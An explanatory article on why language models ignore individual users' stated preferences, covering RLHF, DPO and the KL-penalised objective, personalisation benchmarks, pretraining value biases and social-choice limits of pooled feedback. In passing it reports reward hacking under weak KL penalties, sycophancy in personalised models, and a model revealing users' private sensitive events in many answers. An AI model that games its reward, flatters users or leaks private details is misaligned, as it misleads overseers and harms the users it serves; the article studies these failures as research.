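# Why language models miss individual users' preferences, and the case for realignment

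## What do base model, preference and realignment mean?

In research on large language models, realignment means adjusting how strongly an already trained model follows preferences, whether those that shaped its training or those that a user has stated. The work on individual users starts from cases where a model ignores a stated preference. In the example that *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses to motivate its method, a student says they dislike games and asks for enjoyable ways to study maths, but the model gives them a gamified study plan. A model can produce many different responses to the student, and a plan built on studying with other people would have met both the request and the dislike of games.

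Whether a change in strength can repair such a failure depends on what the model has already learned in training. The answer also depends on what "base model", "preference" and "realignment" mean, since each term has more than one sense in this literature.

### From next-token prediction to preference training

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt and any text that follows it, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) gives a figure of 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba that many realignment experiments use.

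The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Writing x for the prompt, y for the response and π for the model:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

These products quickly become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of about −2.4. To measure how much the student's remark about games raises or lowers the probability of the gamified plan, researchers can compute the plan's log-probability with the remark in the prompt and subtract its log-probability without the remark. The difference is called the log-ratio.

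A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and 2009 being a common year that began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

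That further training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the tokens of those responses. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is much smaller and more carefully chosen. The resulting model reliably treats a prompt as a request.

Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better. A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. Its training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and it learns to give the preferred one the higher score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

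exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives about a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the odds.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of current post-training, concerned largely with style and qualities that are hard to specify. Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning that does not use anyone's preferences, on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

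### The KL-penalised objective

A reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for what people want. If an optimiser pursues its scores without restraint, it finds responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is to choose the model π that maximises

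average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses y sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, both take as their starting point:

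π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The trained model's probability for a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times e raised to the power of the reward divided by β. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of this product over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Taking logarithms of the solution π* and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. When this is substituted into the objective, the log π_ref terms cancel, leaving β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt x. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero exactly when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

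β sets the price of leaving the reference model. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that only two responses to the student are possible. The reference model gives the gamified plan a probability of 80% and the collaborative plan 20%, and the reward model scores the collaborative plan one point higher. The solution multiplies the odds of the collaborative plan by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Probability of the collaborative plan |
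|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 93% |

A large β keeps the trained model close to its reference, and Liu and colleagues note that too large a value limits what alignment can achieve. As β shrinks, the reward determines nearly all of the model's behaviour. They note that this can lead to reward hacking, in which the model fits the quirks of the reward and becomes incoherent or goes off topic. They cite earlier summarisation experiments in which human judges at first liked the summaries more as the model moved away from its reference, then liked them less as it moved further.

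The ideal solution, π*, only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward, and a very improbable one needs a very large reward to become likely. Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over every possible text, so in practice training adjusts a model's parameters to approximate π*.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same solution to avoid training a separate reward model. The rearranged formula expresses the reward through the probabilities of the trained and reference models, plus a term β log Z(x) that is the same for both responses to a prompt. This term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Training then becomes a classification problem on the preference pairs. It raises the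 probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as existing methods, including standard RLHF. It also follows from the formula that a pair of models, one trained from the other, implicitly defines a reward. The realignment methods rely on this result, which lets anyone with access to both models' probabilities work out how that reward ranks responses to a prompt.

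### Two meanings of "preference"

In all of this training, a preference is a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. The judgement can come from the person who wrote the prompt, someone else or an automated system. The Qwen Team used both human and automated labelling to create the pairs for their reward model, with criteria such as truthfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. Developers commonly merge many people's judgements into one training signal, called pooled feedback, without recording who made each judgement.

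A user's preference is what this particular person wants from the answer. It is explicit when the user states it, as the student did, and implicit when the model would have to infer it, for instance from the student's earlier decision to turn down two quiz apps and choose a study group. A user's preference may differ from the raters' preference, since raters as a group might like gamified study plans very much.

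### Two meanings of "base model"

Developers commonly use "base model" to mean a pretrained model that has had no instruction or preference training. The Qwen Team uses the term this way and publishes each size of Qwen2.5 as both a base model and an instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned versions were trained on more than a million supervised examples, then with DPO on about 150,000 pairs, then with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The first two stages explicitly targeted instruction-following, and the guidelines for the reward model included following the given instructions precisely.

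Papers that propose a new method often use "base model" to mean whatever model the method starts from. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), who train models on written safety policies in *PolicyAlign*, label the original instruction-tuned models "Base" in their results. Zhang and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model in their main experiments, and describe all the models they tested as post-trained and instruction-following. But their theoretical passages refer to a "pretrained LLM", which a reader could easily take in the stricter sense.

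If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carries a usable signal about the student's dislike of games, that signal may come from pretraining, from later instruction tuning, or from both. An experiment that begins after both stages cannot separate them, and it shows little about how a purely pretrained model would behave. Even *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which reserves "Base" for pretrained models and builds dialogue systems from several of them, first applies supervised fine-tuning and uses the resulting models as its reference.

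### Three uses of "realignment"

Liu and colleagues use realignment to mean changing the overall strength of alignment. They replace β with β/λ, where λ is the realignment strength. Setting λ to 1 leaves the aligned model as it is, a value above 1 amplifies the effect of preference training, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a value of 0 restores the reference model. In the table above, if β is 1, setting λ to 2 gives the row for 0.5, where the collaborative plan rises from 40% to 65%. The strength can be changed by retraining with a different β or by decoding-time realignment, which blends the outputs of the reference and aligned models as they generate. Zhu and colleagues use the same definition and apply it both in training and at generation. One reason they want an adjustable strength is that conversational models adapted to individual users often become sycophantic.

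Zhang and colleagues use "realignment" to mean a change in the weight of one user's preference. Their λ multiplies only the part of the model's behaviour that depends on the preference text in the prompt, not the part that concerns the question. As before, a value of 1 means no change and a value above 1 means amplification.

These two operations share a symbol but work differently. Increasing the overall strength amplifies whatever the reward model rewards. Suppose that the raters did like games, so that the gamified plan scores one point higher instead of one point lower. At β = 1 the collaborative plan then has a probability of about 8%, and doubling the overall strength reduces it to about 3%, which leaves the student worse off. Giving more weight to the student's own remark helps whatever the raters' taste, provided that the remark already moves the model's probabilities in the right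 direction.

Other authors use "realignment" to mean giving an aligned model new values or policies. For example, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) edits and retrains instruction-tuned Qwen models so that their answers on contested political topics reflect a document called the Public AI Constitution. This changes what the models are aligned to, not only how strongly they are aligned.

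The realignment diagnosis of the student's case belongs with the second use, the weight of one user's preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, an instruction-tuned model can follow instructions in general, but its training objective may not be the best one for a specific user. They treat the model as if it maximised the sum of two rewards, one for answering the question and one for satisfying the stated preference, with a weight on the second that training has fixed implicitly. For this student the weight is too low, so a plan that answers the question well can score highest even if it includes games. On this account, the model's probabilities already reflect what disliking games rules out and how to write a plan without them, so it does not need to learn either. It needs a higher weight on the preference, which one can apply while the model is generating or selecting its answer, with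 no new data or further training.

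## How often do current models miss what a user prefers?

On benchmarks from late 2025 and 2026, the best language models give the answer that suits a particular user in about half of the test cases. They probably fail less often in everyday use, because test designers look for hard cases. A wrong answer can come from any of four faults, and giving the user's preference more weight would not help with all of them.

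A model can fail to find the evidence, as when the student's remark about disliking games is in a conversation from three months ago and has no effect on the answer. It can fail to infer the preference from evidence it already has, such as the two quiz apps that the student turned down. It can fail to update, and keep avoiding games after the student has joined a chess club and come to love them. Or it can identify the preference correctly but fail to apply it, and offer the gamified plan anyway. Giving the preference more weight most directly addresses this last failure. It doesn't help if the model never identified the preference, and it makes the problem worse if the preference is out of date.

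### Scores on four benchmarks

*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested preferences that users reveal only in passing. For example, a simulated user asks for help with an email that happens to mention what they like to eat. When a later question depends on that taste, the model has to pick the one response out of four that fits it, or write its own.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) focuses on preferences that change. It uses six months of generated conversation for each simulated user, about 163,000 tokens on average, and has models choose among five responses. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a benchmark that varies how plainly users express a preference and how much unrelated conversation surrounds it. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers social media feeds, direct messages and calendars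 as well as chat.

| Benchmark | Users | Task | Models | Chance | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 | 1,000 simulated | Choose among four responses, or write one | Six from OpenAI | 25% | GPT-5 variants 40–55% |
| RealPref | 100 simulated | Say whether one suggestion suits the user (also multiple choice and open-ended) | Seven, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5 | 50% | GPT-5 mini 81.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9%, on a subset |
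| HorizonBench | 360 simulated | Choose among five responses | 25 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 20% | Best 52.8%, average 26.3% |
| PersonaMem-v3 | 200, built from pooled real data | 27 tasks across six platforms | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Varies | Best 53.7% |

The abstract of *PersonaMem-v2* gives a slightly lower range of 37–48% for frontier models. GPT-5-Chat scored about the same whether it chose a response (45.6%) or wrote one (46.2%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on HorizonBench, where ten of the 25 models scored below chance.

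The overall score on PersonaMem-v3 combines very uneven results. Most configurations scored 80–98% on not steering every chatbot answer back to the same interest. None scored above 12.5% on warning users who were about to make a mistake, such as someone asking about a train to Newark when their calendar shows a flight from JFK. Scores were also low, at 6–24%, for recommending posts that match a motive the user has never stated.

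Models also scored low on ranking a social media feed, at 25–35%. In this task, the model orders 16 posts, and its score depends on how high it places the one the user later engaged with. If only that post counts as relevant, a random order would score about 18%. The task partly measures how well a model forecasts behaviour, which is hard to predict even when someone's tastes are well known. Scores were 44–58% for ordinary personalised chatbot replies, which are closer to the student's case.

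### What the scores measure

The low scores on HorizonBench are due in large part to how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history, which left 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates. This filter removes questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but it also favours questions where a model's default choice conflicts with what the user wants. A model that ignores the history and follows common defaults can therefore score below 20%. When they required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points, to 38.9%.

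Multiple choice can also make models look better than they are. Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite their four-option questions without any conversation history, and it still got 56.3% right. They suspect the correct option often stands out. For example, if a user dislikes gym routines, the three wrong options may all be gym routines and the right one a dance class. When the same model judged one option at a time as true or false, it scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

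Nearly all of these users are artificial, and PersonaMem-v3 is only a partial exception. It draws on more than a million engagement events from a Meta dataset. The dataset creates artificial users by pooling the histories of about ten real users with similar interests and resampling them. GPT-5.5, also one of the models tested, inferred preferences from these events and wrote the personas, messages and chats around them. The mix of likes and skips is realistic, but nobody could ask the original users whether the inferred preferences were right.

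*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) instead used 550 real conversations from 50 users in a public chatbot dataset. A model listed lasting facts and preferences about each user, called attributes, and human raters checked the list. The raters found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real. Tests on simulated users may therefore understate how hard it is to learn about a person from what they type.

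AI judges are also an imperfect substitute for human raters. Zhang, Liu and August showed three human raters a generic response and a personalised one, and asked which they preferred. AI judges rated the personalised responses more favourably than the humans did, and even the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to responses that opened with a phrase like "Given your interest in machine learning", but these phrases made almost no difference to the human ratings. The human raters were not the users themselves, however, and agreed only modestly with one another.

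In RealPref, Guo and colleagues report much closer agreement, a correlation of 0.88 between their AI judge and human scorers. Their judge had an easier task because it received the user's preference and a detailed scoring guide, and had to decide whether the response followed the preference, not whether anyone would like the result. One of their three scales measures awareness of the preference and gives its higher marks only to responses that mention it. PersonaMem-v3, by contrast, fails a response that announces "I know you like X". A study plan that left out games without mentioning the user's preference would score poorly on RealPref's awareness scale but well on PersonaMem-v3.

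### Failures to find the evidence

In RealPref, scores on open-ended questions fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They also fell when Guo and colleagues kept the length the same but moved unrelated conversation to the end, which put more distance between the user's hints and the question. The decline was clearest in the GPT-5 models. Some other models' scores had less room to fall because those models made little use of preferences in their own writing even when the history was short.

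Models also fail on PersonaMem-v3 partly because they lack or overlook evidence from users' histories, which average about 400,000 tokens. When the prompt contained the entire history, 18% of failures came from overlooking information in it. When models worked from a compressed memory, the needed information was absent or not retrieved in 22–23% of failures.

Other results suggest that finding the evidence is often not the main obstacle. Jiang and colleagues cut the PersonaMem-v2 histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing unrelated maths and coding conversations, and accuracy did not improve significantly. For 200 HorizonBench questions, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations relevant to the preference, typically about 5,300 tokens. They tested two models newer than the 25 in their main evaluation. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, compared with 28.5% with the full history, and Gemini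 4 Argon scored 58.0%, compared with 63.5%.

Search tools did not help either. Replacing the history with the ten turns that best matched the question by keyword cut Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. The conversation needed to answer the question might be about a new job or a diagnosis, with no mention of the preference. Keyword search found that conversation for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than ten turns picked at random would have.

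### Failures to infer the preference

Users are more likely to wonder aloud how anyone uses a treadmill every day than to tell a chatbot "I dislike gym workouts". Guo and colleagues compared direct statements with such indirect remarks and with experiences that users describe over several conversations. Models generally did worse when preferences were expressed less directly, though the decline was not significant for every model. For one Qwen model with a search tool, the average awareness score fell from 4.45 out of 5 for direct statements to 3.70 for preferences revealed over several conversations.

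Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could evidently understand most of the hints in isolation. Given only the relevant conversations and a multiple-choice question, it was right about 96–97% of the time, as were people. Without any history, it was right 56.3% of the time. It struggled when it had to notice the hints in a long history and use them unprompted.

In PersonaMem-v2, the models relied on what is typical of people like the user. Their average accuracy was 48.9% when a preference matched the stereotype for such a user, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it ran against the stereotype. The models therefore did best where a guess from demographics would have worked nearly as well. They did worst when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from other people's, such as when the user pasted someone else's message into the chat. Average accuracy there was 17.5%, below the 25% expected from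 guessing, although it varied widely between models.

Models also infer too much about users. Zhang, Liu and August sorted the attributes that raters had marked as uncertain. Just over half were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. In another 16%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. For example, it inferred from a fictional cover letter that one person had five years of marketing experience.

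Training can improve this kind of inference. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 18,000 questions about other simulated users, and it scored 53.8% on multiple choice, ahead of GPT-5-Chat. The training and test questions came from the same generator, so the gain may not carry over fully to real conversations. Still, the result is some evidence that part of the gap comes from a lack of skill, and giving more weight to an existing signal may not supply that skill.

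### Failures to update

In one *HorizonBench* example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct advice. The user mentions the new job but does not state the new preference at that point. A later question depends on that preference, and one of its five options reflects the old preference, so Li and colleagues can see whether a model still relies on it.

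To make the preference changes realistic, researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about their planned events. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a shift of three points or more, on a seven-point scale, in at least two of six related preferences.

All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on stable ones, but the average difference was small (25.1% against 27.9%). Most of the errors would have occurred even if the preferences had not changed. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. This excess depended on which model wrote the questions. The rate was 38.2% on questions from OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those from Gemini 3 Flash. The accuracy gap is the more robust finding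 because it was nearly the same across all three sets of questions.

The test of relevant conversations gives stronger evidence. When Li and colleagues added one sentence in which the user states the new preference, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 22 points, to 49%, and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11 points, to 69%. The conversations already described the life event, but both models often failed to infer the new preference from it. People can usually make this inference. Given the old preference and the user's account of the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference for 87% of a sample of 60 questions.

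Some preferences expire, such as an interest in cruises once the trip is over. In PersonaMem-v3, GPT-5.5 relied on an expired preference in 25.7% of cases when it worked from notes it wrote and revised itself. With Mem0, a commercial memory product that stores short facts and retrieves those closest to the question, the rate was 51.4%. A stored fact about cruises still closely matches a question about holidays even after the preference has expired.

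### Failures to apply the preference

In RealPref, on histories of 142,000 tokens, a single sentence reminding the model to recall the user's preferences improved the GPT-5 models' answers about as much as worked examples or a search tool did. The reminder contained no information about the user. When it helped, the model must already have been able to find and infer the preference but had not done so until reminded, which is the pattern the realignment view predicts.

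Even when HorizonBench added a sentence spelling out the new preference, GPT-6 Astra missed about half of the questions. The answer options may account for some of these errors, since the model could name the preference an option expressed only 81.6% of the time when it read the option alone. Even allowing for this, the model often failed to choose the option that matched a preference it had been told. An earlier benchmark, PrefEval, examines preferences that users state outright.

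A model can also over-personalise, which means using a preference where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful to the answer. Zhang, Liu and August had people and models select which of a user's attributes should affect the response to a given prompt. People selected about 20% of the attributes, while models selected 40–60%. One small model produced an argument that a user's creativity should shape the answer to a simple factual question.

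The researchers then gave the models only the attributes that the human raters had chosen, so the models no longer had to select them. Raters still judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than generic ones. On average, responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly better than the generic versions, and those from two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, were slightly worse. Evidently, a model can have the right preference and use it without improving the answer. The benchmarks PrefDisco and BenchPreS are also relevant to this problem.

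Giving a model a memory can reduce or increase over-personalisation. Jiang and colleagues used PersonaMem-v3 to score models on whether they avoid unwanted personalisation in three situations: general questions that need no personalisation, conversations where a sensitive event in the user's life should stay out of the answer, and cases where personal details would be awkward or the user had asked the model not to use them. With the full history in the prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0%. When each model worked from its own written notes instead, GPT-5.5's score fell to 71.0% and Gemini's rose to 69.9%.

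Gemini's handling of sensitive events changed the most. It revealed private information in 36.6% of answers when it had the full history, and in 6.5% when it had only its notes. To check whether Gemini had left such events out of its notes, Jiang and colleagues had Gemini and GPT-5.5 swap notes. GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's notes, and Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's, which suggests that the two models treat the same stored information differently.

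## What do pretraining and pooled feedback miss about individual users?

Neither pretraining nor pooled feedback gives a model any information about the person who will write the next prompt. Both leave the model with strong defaults, which may not suit a student who dislikes games.

### The pretrained model's mixture of writers

A pretrained model learns to predict text whoever wrote it, so it has to spread its probability over continuations that many different people might have written. One can picture the result as an average over kinds of writer w, weighted by how likely each kind is to have produced a text that begins with the prompt x:

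π(y | x) = Σ P(w | x) × P(y | x, w), summed over w.

If four in five people who write about enjoyable ways to study maths recommend games, a well-fitted model recommends games about 80% of the time. The student's remark about disliking games changes that probability. But the training text also contains many replies whose writers overlooked what the other person had just said. The pretraining objective rewards predicting those replies as much as considerate ones, so it doesn't favour the answer that suits the student.

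The mixture also leans towards some values more than others, and these values differ between models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave every token in its vocabulary. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

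The same split appeared in the word probabilities of a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, both in their instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained versions those were built from. This is good evidence that the difference began in pretraining. To test whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from the two instruction-tuned versions with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early and then levelled off about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset most of the gap, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third reward model, based on Qwen.

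These tests used one-word answers, which are very different from a study plan, but they show that a reward model's scores reflect both the raters' choices and the text its starting model learned from. A bias towards friendship might help the student who wants to study with others, but it would come from the developer's choice of starting model and would apply equally to a student who prefers to work alone.

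### What later training stages change

Supervised fine-tuning can quickly change the opinions a model expresses, even when the data aren't meant to change them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how Llama 3 and Qwen3 models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points.

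The two datasets explain much of this. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they passed on these opinions unintentionally.

Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed the models' opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses mostly took the same stance and differed in tone, length or style. However, SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs of responses with opposite stances, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, while standard RLHF still left it almost unchanged. Preference training can therefore change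 a model's opinions substantially, but the result depends on the algorithm and on whether the paired responses differ in the relevant respect. If no rater compares a study plan with games to one without, the data provide no information about that choice.

Bhatia and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, so their results are compatible with models inheriting values from pretraining. A model can keep a preference for words about relationships while its stance on immigration follows its fine-tuning data.

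### Steering a model with examples

Strong defaults would matter less if a description of the user could easily override them. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) define in-context steerability as the ability to change output probabilities in response to new information in the prompt. They compared the steerability of pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama by showing each model a few of a person's choices, such as answers to a values survey, and asking it to predict the next one.

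Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in seven. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot responses a person would prefer, a task close to what instruction tuning targets. But on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, instruction tuning improved accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and reduced it in two. The tuned models could still use examples to work out what task to do, but they were worse at using them to depart from their defaults.

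Much of the damage was overconfidence. When the tuned Gemma models wrongly predicted a person's answer to the World Values Survey, they put far too much probability on the wrong answer. Tuning lowered their accuracy only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised the average loss, which is minus the log-probability of the person's real answer, from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the geometric mean of the probability they gave the real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%.

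This gives the realignment view some support, since a model that still picks out the right answer but assigns badly scaled probabilities may need only an adjustment. Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on sequences of examples from the same person or source so that it learns to update its predictions as examples accumulate. They normally start from the pretrained model, but when they started from the instruction-tuned one, most of the lost performance came back, which is a further hint that the skill was still there. However, that training used about 38,800 sequences, so it may have taught the skill again instead of uncovering it.

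The student's case is also easier than most of these tests, because the student states the preference. Instruction-tuned models follow a plain description better than pretrained ones do. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, instruction-tuned models gave a valid answer more than 70% of the time from a description alone, while pretrained models did so less than 20% of the time. Instruction tuning thus seems to make models easier to steer with an instruction but harder to steer with examples of what someone likes.

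### How pooled choices reverse a preference

Even if the starting model had no leanings, preference training could still misrepresent what raters value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses one response over another with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how much more they value the first. If one person made many comparisons, a reward model could recover d from how often they chose each response. Pooled feedback gives only the average of the raters' choice probabilities, which need not reflect the average of their values.

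Suppose that 70% of people value response X over response Y by 1 unit, while the other 30% value Y over X by 3 units. Average utility favours Y by 0.2, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. People in the larger group choose X with probability σ(1), or 73.1%. People in the smaller group choose it with probability σ(−3), or 4.7%. In the pool, X therefore wins

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these data gives X the higher score, by log(0.526/0.474) = 0.104.

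The order reverses because σ flattens out as preferences get stronger. The smaller group's preference is three times as strong, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from 50%. Someone who already chooses Y 95% of the time could choose it only slightly more often, even if they preferred it much more strongly.

The KL-penalised objective can make the trained model almost always choose X over Y, even when X leads by only 0.104. If the reference model gives X and Y equal probability, the trained model's odds of choosing X over Y are exp(0.104/β). The table compares these odds with those of a model trained on the true average utility.

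| β | Probability of X with the learned reward | Probability of X with average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | Less than 0.01% |

Every user gets the same probabilities, whichever group they belong to. At the smaller β, people who strongly prefer Y almost never see it.

With more than two responses, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled data ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning against the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

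Borda count can favour a response that few people like very much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, so Borda count ranks them first. The paper extends the Borda result to DPO.

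The ranking also depends on which responses developers show to raters. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO favours. They also used a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car, and estimated the rewards of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons was enough to change the Borda winner, even though everyone's opinions stayed the same.

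Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling can still produce a ranking that matches average utility, if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. Random lapses of attention might meet these conditions. The 70/30 example does not, because the conditions would make the difference between two departures symmetric around zero, and in the example a small group feels strongly while a large group feels mildly.

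The Borda result also depends on how flexible the reward model is. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers reward models that can only score a response by a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. Under that restriction, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank response B above response A even when every rater prefers A, which a true Borda count would never do. Real reward models are more flexible, but they still cannot give every possible response an arbitrary score, so their behaviour may differ from what the Borda theorem predicts.

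One can also object to average utility as the standard, because it treats one person's 3 units as worth three times another person's 1 unit. Many economists and philosophers would dispute that comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves note that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a developer might defend Borda count for that reason. But both standards impose a single ranking on everyone, so either one leaves somebody with a response they like less.

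### How much average utility can pooling lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve by the average utility of the model the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

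Their analysis puts each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that choices follow σ(s × d), where s is how sharply choices respond to a difference in utility. They write this number as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty. If every person supplies one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ).

The proof describes a small group that cares only about one response and a large group that slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly half of its comparisons, even though the one the small group wants has a much higher average utility than the rest. No method can identify that response from these comparisons except by guessing.

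RLHF and DPO do worse than this limit when s is large. Without a KL constraint, their distortion is at most the square of the expression above, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to s.

| Sharpness s | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO, no KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The 70/30 example fits this scale with s = 3, which makes the two groups' differences 1/3 and 1. If each group gives its less preferred response a utility of 0, the average utility is 0.23 for X and 0.30 for Y. Choosing X gives a ratio of 1.29, well within the limits.

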